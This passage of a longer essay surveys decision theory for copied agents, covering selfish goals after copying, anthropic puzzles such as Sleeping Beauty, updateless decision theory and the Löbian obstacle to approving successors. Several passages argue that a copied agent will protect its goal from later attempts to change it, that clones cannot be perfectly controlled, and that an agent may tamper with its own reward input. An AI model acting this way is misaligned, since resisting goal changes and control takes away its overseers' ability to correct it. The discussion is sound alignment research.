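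A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to rewind their values to an earlier state. The chooser's present values give it no reason to do this, because it would lose 1 unit of pleasure by rewinding. Someone who rewinds must be relying on a standard other than their present values. Wei Dai says people do judge themselves by such a standard, though nobody knows quite how it works. He also notes that rewinding to before the first observation would remove the selfishness completely. He doesn't decide between freezing, rewinding and keeping a decision theory that seems irrational.

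### Whether the conflict is a mistake

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has told Wei Dai that she sees the conflict as a failure of rationality. She argues that it always makes sense for an agent to commit in advance to caring about its copies. In her theory, an agent can care only about its own observations, but if it has several copies, they all value one another equally. She compares selfish copies to a person whose present and future selves disagree because of hyperbolic discounting, and expects a rational agent to settle either disagreement by negotiating with itself.

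abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in their version of the wiki entry on updateless decision theory, describe a hyperbolic discounter for whom $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks. In effect, this person divides each sum by the delay. A year ahead, $100 in 52 weeks scores 1.9 and $200 in 53 weeks scores 3.8, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Half a week before the first payment, the scores are 200 and 133, and the person takes the $100. With a constant discount factor, the ratio between the two sums never changes, so there is no conflict.

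The comparison with hyperbolic discounting works well before copying, because in both cases an earlier agent can foresee a choice it dislikes and would give something up to prevent it. It works less well afterwards. A hyperbolic discounter will face similar choices again, so its present self can accept a rule that leaves it worse off now and better off later. The egoist's copy that makes the choice faces only one, and the other copy has nothing to offer in exchange for the 2 units. An agreement has to come before the copies know their roles, and an agent copied by accident has no chance to make one.

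Kosoy's claim that the commitment always makes sense also seems to depend on the original's weights. It holds for the egoist because w is ½. An original that gives the chooser a weight of 0.8 values keeping at 0.8 and giving at 0.4, so it would lose by committing to give. Her theory makes copies value one another equally, but an agent could have a goal that weights them unequally without miscalculating anything.

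Wei Dai thinks it is still an open question what to do about such values. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by giving the agent a utility function that can't contain "me" in the problematic sense, but he doubts that this helps people, who do seem to have selfish values. After Kosoy explained her approach, he still thought most of the problems he had listed were wide open, partly because promising ideas in philosophy so often lead to new difficulties.

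Others deny that the original and the chooser have to agree. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends time-slice rationality, the view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. If so, the chooser has no more duty to carry out the original's plan than a stranger's. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the disagreement about updatelessness largely semantic, a matter of which questions interest people and how they use words like "right".

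Predicting whether a selfish goal will survive copying doesn't require settling who is right about rationality. Even if the chooser makes no mistake by keeping, the original expects to gain 0.5 units from changing the goal. If the original can foresee the copying and rewrite itself, it will probably change the goal. Once the chooser exists, it has the opposite incentive, and by the usual argument it will protect its selfish goal from later attempts to change it.

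### The hidden conflict in the copy-centred agent

Orseau's copy-centred agent counts all its direct copies equally, but these include only agents that will be copied from it in the future. Its own twin isn't one of them, so counting copies equally doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose the environment copies the agent to slots 1 and 2, where the first copy sees a green light and the second sees a red one. The copy that sees green knows it is in slot 1, so it gives no weight to the line of agents that continues from slot 2. Suppose it then faces the egoist's choice, with rewards in place of pleasure, and can either keep a reward of 1 or give the other copy a reward of 2. The original agent valued keeping at ½ × 1 = 0.5 and giving at ½ × 2 = 1, but the copy in slot 1 values keeping at 1 and giving at 0. The original cared about all its copies, but after one observation the two copies ignore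 each other's rewards.

This never shows up in Orseau's results because his agents can't affect one another. If V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two lines, the original's future is worth

½V₁ + ½V₂

If the copies can't interact, nothing that happens in slot 1 can change V₂, so each copy also maximizes the sum by maximizing its own term. But if the agent in slot 1 can send rewards to slot 2, its actions affect V₂, and the best choice for V₁ may be bad for the sum. The original and its copies therefore agree only because Orseau assumes they don't interact.

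The copy-centred agent's copies disagree with it because they know their slots, unlike the dynamic slot-centred agent's copies, which disappointed it because they lacked that knowledge. As long as both copies see the same things, each counts both lines, so the original might give something up to keep the lights the same colour.

One way to repair the copy-centred agent is to fix the weights at the time of copying, so that each copy keeps giving a weight of ½ to its twin's line whatever it sees. Each copy's goal would then match the original's, but each would have to predict the other's actions, which Orseau's agents never have to do. In practice copies will often share electricity, storage or money, so the conflict is likely to matter outside his framework.

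### Agents with separate reward channels

A reward-driven agent tries to maximise a signal that arrives through its own input, so the input channel plays the role of "me" in its goal. After copying, there are two channels. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider two ways an agent might be copied by accident. A network transfer might fail to delete the agent at its old location, or the parts of one agent might lose contact and carry on as separate agents with the same code.

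Brcic and Yampolskiy define an agent's "locus of self" by where the information used to calculate its reward comes from. If all of that information is private to one running system, the agent is self-interested. Their theorem on "misaligned embodiment" is that if somebody mistakenly clones such an agent, neither clone can perfectly control the other. The proof is a sketch, and it assumes that the clones need the same scarce resource to increase their rewards, so they compete for it and neither has a reason to obey the other. The theorem rules out only perfect control. It doesn't imply that the clones will fight, and they have less reason to do so if the resource is plentiful. Brcic and Yampolskiy also doubt that having the same program will make clones cooperate, because human minds are quite similar as minds go, and people still often fail to cooperate.

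They propose avoiding the conflict by having agents "mirror" rewards, meaning that both calculate the same reward from shared information. In the egoist's case, a designer could send each copy the average of the two pleasures as its reward. The chooser would then receive 0.5 for keeping and 1 for giving, so it would give. But this requires a working connection. If the clones arose because two parts of a system lost contact, they have probably also lost the information needed to calculate the same reward.

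Mirroring the rewards makes the copies act alike, but their goals still differ because each wants a high signal in its own channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents modelled on AIXI that can alter their own inputs with a "delusion box". If the chooser had one and could set its own reward to 5, it would prefer this to the 1 it gets for giving, even if the other copy then got nothing. Two paperclip maximisers would not have this reason to use the box, because a false reading doesn't add any paperclips.

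## Which copy am I? Shared goals and self-locating beliefs

A copy has to form beliefs about which copy it is. These self-locating beliefs can lead it to act against its original's wishes even when both have exactly the same goal. This can happen even with an unselfish goal, such as making paperclips, which seems to solve the egoist's problem because all the copies agree about which outcomes are better.

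### The green and red rooms

Yudkowsky's example has 20 copies of an agent and a "coin" that is really a binary digit of pi. The agent has never looked up the digit, so it gives each result a probability of 1/2. On heads, 18 copies wake up in green rooms and 2 in red ones. On tails, 2 wake up in green rooms and 18 in red ones. An experimenter then asks each copy in a green room whether to take a bet. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The copies care equally about one another, so each wants the highest total.

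| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total if the green rooms say yes | 18 − 6 = $12 | 2 − 54 = −$52 |

Before the experiment, a plan to say yes has an expected value of ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20, so the original wants its copies to refuse. Each copy has an 18 in 20 chance of seeing green on heads and a 2 in 20 chance on tails, so a copy that wakes up and sees green uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability of heads to 90%. Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60. Every copy in a green room reasons the same way, and together they accept a bet that loses $20 on average.

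Yudkowsky also gives a version with paperclips, in which answering yes creates 1 paperclip on heads and destroys 3 on tails. The bet's expected value is −1 paperclip before the update and +0.6 after it. Selfishness can't explain the reversal in this version. The original would give up as much as $20 in the money version, or 1 paperclip in this one, to have copies that don't update on the colour of their rooms. Yudkowsky concluded that agents that update this way will tend to rewrite themselves so that they no longer do, whatever their goals are.

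The update would be harmless if only one copy made the decision. Suppose the experimenter picks one of the 20 at random and offers the bet only if that copy is in a green room. Beforehand, planning to say yes is worth ½ × 0.9 × 12 − ½ × 0.1 × 52 = +$2.80, so the original and the copy both want to accept. An offer is nine times as likely on heads as on tails, which makes it evidence about the coin. In Yudkowsky's version, somebody in a green room gets the offer however the coin lands. Readers of his example found the same conflict among 20 ordinary people who draw marbles and vote, so it doesn't depend on copying. Copies are especially likely to run into it because they share a goal and give the same answer without arranging to.

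Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility. On heads, 18 copies share the decision, and on tails 2 do. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2 to each copy, so they refuse. This works because the update multiplied each result's weight by its number of green rooms, and sharing the responsibility divides by the same number. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, though he wasn't happy with the alternatives either.

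### Sleeping Beauty and the two sampling assumptions

The rooms always hold 20 copies. What a copy should believe is more controversial when the coin decides how many copies there are, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If a fair coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? The equivalent question for a software agent is whether one copy of it is running or two, when copies can't see each other.

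There are two standard answers, which Armstrong states as rules for any observer:

- The self-sampling assumption: keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers who exist in that world.
- The self-indication assumption: treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what you know.

Under self-sampling, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each. Under self-indication, the three possible awakenings are equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Philosophers call people who answer 1/2 halfers and people who answer 1/3 thirders.

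| | Heads, on waking | It is Monday | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each row contains something odd. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so it seems that waking shouldn't change her credence in heads from 1/2. It also seems that her credence in heads should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Ordinary updating doesn't allow both. Orseau's estimate of an agent's slot follows the thirder position.

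Another difficulty with self-sampling is that the answer depends on the "reference class", the group of observers that one might have been. If a copy in a green room counts all 20 copies, it reaches 90%. If it counts only copies that see green, it was certain to see green either way, so it stays at 50% and no longer conflicts with its original. Self-indication avoids this choice, but it makes agents surprisingly confident that they have many copies. Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its owner has secretly made it one of a million indistinguishable copies, and that otherwise it is the only one. Self-indication gives the first possibility a million times more weight, which raises its probability to 99.9%. In Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, a philosopher uses the same reasoning to bet at enormous odds that the universe is the larger of two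 candidates, even against strong experimental evidence.

Philosophers and physicists still disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) considers a version in which tails puts a copy of Beauty into a second laboratory. A visitor enters one of the two laboratories without knowing the result. He is certain to find a Beauty there if the coin landed tails, but has an even chance if it landed heads, so when he finds one he gives heads a probability of 1/3. A halfer, who thinks Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2, can reply that the visitor might have found an empty room, but Beauty could not have observed her own absence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position.

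### Deciding without the disputed probability

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is about what Beauty should do, and it leaves open what she should believe. He thinks the usual ways of settling a probability fail here. If Beauty always guesses "tails" over a long series of experiments, she is right in half the experiments but at two thirds of her awakenings, and the concept of frequency doesn't determine whether to count experiments or awakenings. Bets don't settle the probability either, because their value depends on how much the copies care about one another.

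He supposes that Beauty can buy a coupon for £x each time she wakes up, and that it pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Two copies buy on tails and one buys on heads. If the original adds up its copies' gains, a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive below £2/3. If it averages the gains over the copies that exist, the policy is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

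which is positive below £1/2. The first original wants its copies to bet as thirders would, and the second wants them to bet as halfers would. Both use only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, so the whole difference comes from their goals.

If an agent averages over outsiders as well as its copies, the most it will pay falls in between. This limit is £4/7 with one outsider and about £0.65 with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Armstrong points out that this mirrors the problem with reference classes. An averaging agent's bets depend on which group it cares about, just as a halfer's beliefs depend on which group of agents it might have been.

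What a copy will pay depends on both its probabilities and whether it treats its own decision as determining what the other copy does. The next table gives the highest price a copy will pay if it wants the largest total.

| | Heads at 1/2 | Heads at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the coupon it buys itself | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Counts the coupons of both copies | £2/3 | £4/5 |

The original wants its copies to pay no more than £2/3, and two different kinds of copy will keep to that limit. A copy that pays up to £4/5 counts its twin twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payoff. The copies in the green rooms made the same mistake. Sharing the responsibility corrects it because each copy then leaves its twin out of the payoff.

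The most a selfish copy will pay for a bet that returns £1 on tails depends on what selfishness means. Suppose tails creates both Sleeping Beauty and an identical agent called Snow White, while heads creates only one of them, chosen with equal probability. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she gives no weight to worlds where Snow White exists alone. Buying the bet at price x is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x to her, so she will pay up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that one, since it has the same mind. For her, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, so she will pay up to £1/2.

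To get these answers for selfish copies, Armstrong needs an extra principle. Identical agents should decide alike in any two situations that offer them the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist could object that this relies on an unstated assumption that one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. Armstrong replies that every selfish agent would want all the others to follow the principle, so one can think of it as a deal between them. He adds that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

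Copies soon stop being identical, and anthropic decision theory handles this with "linkings", which are beliefs that restrict the combinations of decisions two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical copies, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they would decide alike even if they believed it. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, the copies can still rely on making the same decision at prices below £2/3 or above about £0.72, but not in between. For agents that differ more than this, the theory also needs an agreed way to divide the gains from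 cooperating, which Armstrong doesn't provide.

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) removes the conflict by changing what Beauty maximises. If she bets to maximise the growth rate of her wealth rather than the expected payoff of each bet, her strategy is the same before she falls asleep and after she wakes. This suits one person whose winnings carry over from Monday to Tuesday, but two copies with separate bank accounts would first have to pool their money.

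### The updateless remedy

An updateless agent avoids the loss in the green rooms by scoring policies before it has seen anything. "Say yes if the room is green" scores −$20 and "say no" scores 0, so its copies say no. They can still react to what they see, because a policy may prescribe different actions for different rooms, but they give each result of the coin toss a weight of ½ even after seeing green. The same rule makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging, and Armstrong describes his own theory as the version of this rule for problems about self-location.

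*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI systems and teams should judge their choices from before the game started, while a person may reasonably care more about the self that is choosing now. It also gives a technical reason, which is that an agent judging from the start can ignore situations that its own policy never leads to. An agent judging from inside the game needs beliefs about being in those situations, and the formulas for those beliefs can divide by zero.

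Yudkowsky was reluctant to give up updating altogether. A large enough universe would contain, by pure chance, short-lived brains with any possible memories, which physicists call Boltzmann brains. An agent that doesn't treat its experience as evidence about where it is can't conclude that it isn't a Boltzmann brain because its experience is orderly. Such an agent would have given up on the question of what to believe, though it could still act sensibly, since a brain that lasts for a moment achieves nothing under any policy and so only the longer-lived cases affect a policy's value.

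Relying permanently on the starting probabilities can also lead to bad results if they were badly wrong. The remedy is also much less clear when agents have different goals. Suppose A can cheat B, and B can then punish A, though doing so also harms B. If A can predict B, an updateless B will adopt a policy of punishing cheating, which gives A a reason not to cheat. But A could equally adopt a policy of cheating whatever it predicts, expecting B to see that punishment is pointless. Each agent does best if its own policy is fixed and the other has to adapt to it.

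Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory but isn't sure that it is on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this kind of race to commit as an open problem. Another problem concerns a population of mostly updateless agents with a few causal ones, paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If there are 99 updateless agents and one causal agent, and nobody can tell them apart, the updateless agents cooperate and average about 1.98 each, while the causal agent defects and gets 3. So one altered copy in a large group of cooperating copies would do better than the rest, and would have a reason to stay as it is. Wei Dai also asks where an agent's preferences between adding and averaging come from,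 if the dispute about self-location is a dispute about preferences.

Other critics question whether the original's preference should matter to the copy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recalls the standard view that people can benefit from being irrational. A man with a secret would be safer if a would-be blackmailer knew he would refuse to pay, even though paying would be the sensible choice once she had made her demand. On this view, an original might benefit from copies that ignore the colour of their rooms, even if it isn't rational for the copies to do so. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adds that the two sampling assumptions have their own justification as rules of belief, so a losing combination of beliefs and decision theory doesn't show that the beliefs are wrong.

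These objections matter less for predicting what agents will do. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent should make itself updateless, if it can, when it expects its future self to act against its present preferences. Most later agents would then descend from agents that had done this.

### Keeping the update and changing the decision rule

Another possible remedy is for each copy to hold a thirder's beliefs and count only its own coupon. The table of coupon prices shows that it then pays the right price. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how generally this approach works. CDT is causal decision theory, and the "ex ante optimal" policy is the one that looks best beforehand. The paper builds on an earlier result that when all the agents are exact copies, the best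 policy is always among those that a causal agent with a thirder's beliefs would accept.

They extend the idea to predictors by treating a prediction as a kind of copy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or also take an open box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the open one. A causal agent normally takes both. But if it thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation inside the predictor, leaving the open box is worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. If a less accurate predictor simulates the agent only after one result of a coin toss, the agent is in the same position as Sleeping Beauty.

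The green-room example shows that the guarantee is weaker than it first appears. Suppose a single no cancels the bet. If all the other copies in green rooms say no, one more no makes no difference, so a causal agent loses nothing by refusing. But if the others all say yes, its answer determines whether the bet goes ahead, and by its updated beliefs a yes is worth $5.60. Refusing and accepting are therefore both stable, and the copies' beliefs give them no reason to choose refusing over accepting. Cooper and colleagues also find cases where no reasonable self-locating beliefs work, because a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes something that depends on it.

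### Why being one of two copies is not like a coin toss

Wei Dai argues that uncertainty about which copy one is may not fit into expected utility theory. One of the theory's axioms, independence, requires that an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". This is reasonable when p is the probability of a state of the world, because only one possible world is real and what would have happened in the others shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But when p is the probability of being a particular copy, both copies are real, and what happens to one can change what is best for the other.

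In his example, somebody copies an agent while it sleeps, and the original and the clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be that one. The agent wants at least one of the two to get a working vaccine. The original and the clone think alike, so they press the same button.

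| What both copies do | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|
| Press A | 50% |
| Press B | 50% |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 75% |
| Press C | 100% |

To either copy, pressing C means an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so by the independence axiom it should also be indifferent between either of them and an even mixture. Yet C is clearly best. It is better even than having each copy toss a coin, which gives the same probabilities, because two separate coins match half the time, while C always gives the two copies different vaccines.

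Expected utility works again if each outcome describes what happens to both copies ("the original gets A and the clone gets B"). But the calculation then doesn't use the probability of being the original. Wei Dai concludes that such a probability needs a new meaning within some wider decision theory. Until it has one, he thinks it's unclear what halfers and thirders disagree about.

### Agents that predict themselves

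In these examples, the copies know that they are copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* examines how agents could find this out. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. This lets them treat their own choices as evidence about a copy's choices.

In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above, and each cares only about its reward in the present round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from a large set. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy (2 instead of 1), but 1 less against an independent player, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates only if it thinks the other is more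 likely than not to be a copy.

If α is below ½, both agents begin by defecting. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn from the set would defect for k rounds against a defector. If the players are copies, only one policy had to behave this way, which has probability m_k. If they are independent, two policies did, with probability m_k². The odds that the other is a copy are therefore α to (1−α)·m_k, and the agent cooperates once

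α > m_k / (1 + m_k)

For example, let m_k fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over the first three rounds, and then slowly towards 0.1.

| Rounds of defection so far | m_k | α must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Identical agents that start with α at 0.2 defect three times and then cooperate forever. If they start with α at 0.05, they always defect, because even endless agreement isn't enough to convince them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for a high starting α on the grounds that a universe with two identical agents has a much shorter description than one with two different agents of similar complexity.

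The example favours cooperation because both agents have identical histories and see everything the other does. In richer environments, an agent may come to believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It then never departs, so it never finds out whether it was wrong. Self-prediction also doesn't seem to prevent the loss in the green rooms. These agents update on what they observe and treat their own choices as evidence about other agents' choices, and this combination makes the copies say yes.

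The general theory requires agents that no computer could run, and it guarantees consistent predictions only if they all share the same reflective oracle or a similar device. It also leaves open how such an agent could change its own decision algorithm or goals and be sure that the new version would serve the aims of the old one.

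## Whether an agent can prove that its copy is safe

One way to be sure that a new version of an agent will serve the old one's aims is to prove it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that act only on what they can prove. They found that the obvious way for such an agent to approve a successor fails, because the agent can't prove that reasoning as strong as its own is sound. It fails even if the successor is a perfect copy and the two share a goal that mentions neither of them.

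### Judging a successor without predicting it

The theorem that realistic agents keep their goals assumes that an agent correctly foresees what its successor will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that detailed foresight is often impossible, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this limit the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and call reasoning about successors within it Vingean reflection. The usual theory of expected utility conflicts with the principle.

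An agent can't list an exact copy's actions in advance, even though the copy is no smarter than the agent, because the copy will receive inputs that the agent hasn't seen. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they could conclude that it would play to win. An agent that judges its copy this way has to reason about whatever the copy might do, without knowing which action it will take.

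Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it approves of successors very similar to itself, which in turn approve of successors similar to themselves, as one tile repeats across a floor.

### The step that the agent can't prove

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent's goal is G, for example that its machinery never hurts anyone. It takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G, and its copy will follow the same rule. To approve the copy, the original could argue like this:

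1. The copy will take some action b.
2. It takes b only if it has a proof in T that b leads to G.
3. So T proves that b leads to G.
4. So b does lead to G.

The original can establish the first three steps by reading the copy's program. Step 4 needs the statement □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action the copy might take. This looks harmless, since the original acts on proofs in T all the time. But it now has to prove, inside T, that such proofs can be relied on. Löb's theorem severely limits when it can do so:

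If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. The original can therefore complete step 4 only for actions that it could prove safe itself, one by one, without mentioning the copy. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and therefore 0 = 1. A theory that proves a contradiction proves every statement, so the agent would approve any action.

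The theorem holds for any theory that meets three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions, and that can also express sentences about its own proofs:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that T proves □φ → φ and take a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

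1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent. It proves □ψ as well, so it proves φ. The three conditions let T carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. In the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, so the assumption of Löb's theorem holds for every φ. If the agent can also form sentences like ψ about its own knowledge, the logic becomes inconsistent. The paper offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency, though any such logic has to give up something the proof uses.

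### How the chain of copies runs down

An agent can still vouch for a theory weaker than its own. A theory T₁ can be built by adding to a theory T₀ an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds to T₁ an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can complete step 4 for a successor that uses T₂, but not for one that uses T₃.

| Generation | Theory it uses | Strongest theory it can trust in a successor |
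|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂ |
| First | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | None in this series |

Starting from T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand generations, but the chain still ends. None of these successors is an exact copy, because each uses a weaker theory than its predecessor and may be unable to justify actions that its predecessor could. This limits only the number of generations, so the original in the table could make a million direct successors that use T₂, as long as it can also prove that they won't interfere with one another.

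An agent meets the obstacle even if it never copies itself. Tomorrow it will still act on proofs in T, so today it needs step 4 to show that carrying on unchanged, or moving to another machine, is safe. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering rewriting itself can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite is sound. Deletion may be easier to approve. If the machinery stops when the agent does, the agent may be able to prove that deleting itself will hurt nobody, because no later decisions follow, even though it can't prove the same about carrying on.

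### Constructions that keep the chain going

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two ways to build an endless chain of agents. Weaver describes both as sequences in which each agent can use a proof to justify starting the next, without any agent's deductive power falling below a chosen level.

One of them uses a countdown that never reaches zero. Let N be the position of the first proof of a contradiction in a list of all possible proofs in standard set theory. Agent number n in the chain uses a theory with the axiom that if N exists, then N − n levels of trust remain. If N exists, the chain runs down as in the table, and agent n still has one more level than agent n + 1. If N doesn't exist, set theory is consistent, and agent n can use this to prove that agent n + 1 will be right about any goal of the form "no step ever goes wrong". So agent n can approve agent n + 1 without knowing whether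 N exists. Mathematicians expect that it doesn't, in which case the chain has no end. But the agents' trust depends on a question about set theory that has nothing to do with their work, and their theories still differ by a number, so they aren't exact copies.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory. It contains an unspecified number κ and an axiom that if the theory proves something about κ, and κ is above 0, the same thing is true of κ − 1. Suppose that each agent has to prove that its machinery will hurt nobody now or in the next κ steps. Its successor, starting one step later, proves the same about its own next κ steps. From the successor's proof, the original can conclude only that nobody will be hurt in the successor's first step or the κ − 1 steps after it. Together with the original's present step, these are all the steps the original has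 to cover, so an agent can approve an exact copy. The drawbacks are that the agent's goal has to contain κ and that the agent never proves that nobody will ever get hurt.

An agent can also fail if its theory lets it trust its own proofs completely. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button on some day, and may take any action that it has proved will lead to this. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's agent will also do only what leads to a press, so it can safely leave the button alone. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats it as the opposite of the Löbian obstacle, since here the agent trusts its future self too much.

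James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gives a simpler way for an agent to approve its copy, though he notes that the idea is at least 13 years old. Payor considers a program that has to say whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts some other program Y as its successor. Every program in the chain should say yes to the chocolate. A natural design accepts Y if T proves that Y and every program in any chain of successors starting with Y will take the chocolate. A program with this design can't accept itself, because of the same gap at step 4.

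Payor changes what the program has to prove. He calls a program X good if

X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good.

The new program accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To prove this program good, T must show that the program takes the chocolate, which it does by design, and that if T proves Y good, then T proves Y good. The second part is trivial, so the program accepts an exact copy of itself. It also accepts the first design and every successor that the first design would have accepted.

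The program proves only that a proof of safety will exist for each successor that comes up. Concluding that all the successors will take the chocolate also requires assuming that T's proofs are true, which the program can't prove in T. The program also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good. Getting from there to a proof that Y is good again requires assuming in T that T's proofs are true. Payor calls the method brittle and thinks a better account of self-knowledge should make such manual adjustments unnecessary.

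### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), he didn't show that any such agent tiles. Abram Demski's post *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains how probabilistic reasoning differs from logical proof here. An agent can think that its belief about φ is very probably accurate without thinking that φ is probably true, because it may believe that φ is almost certainly false.

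The change has a drawback for copies, because Löb's theorem can also help them cooperate. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C stand for "both cooperate". If T proves C, both find the proof they need and cooperate, so T proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T then proves C, and they do cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, another post by Demski, says that this "Löbian handshake" doesn't carry over directly to probabilities. Even between agents that rely on proofs, a difference in the strength of their theories can prevent it. Demski thinks a related lemma by Payor looks more suitable for uncertain agents.

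An agent that gives up proof needs some other way to assign probabilities to statements that it hasn't had time to check. Logical induction, which *Seeking Collaborators* credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market. The prices have to be good enough that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the agent's later prices were predictably better than its present ones, a strategy could profit from the difference, so in the long run the agent comes to defer to its later self:

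P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) ≈ p

Suppose an agent thinks a complicated program has a 30% chance of being free of errors. If it learned that its later self would put the chance at 90%, it would raise its own estimate to about 90%, even without a proof that its later self reasons correctly.

But the guarantee covers only the long run. Demski and colleagues say that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Payor adds that the disturbances have to be finite in the limit, which leaves room for bad beliefs about a particular safety question. The method is also far too slow to use. It gives an agent reason to trust its later self's beliefs, but that self could use them to pursue a different goal. Applying the result to copies is harder still, because it concerns one sequence of beliefs, and two copies with different evidence produce two.

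### Newer results for agents that maximise expected utility

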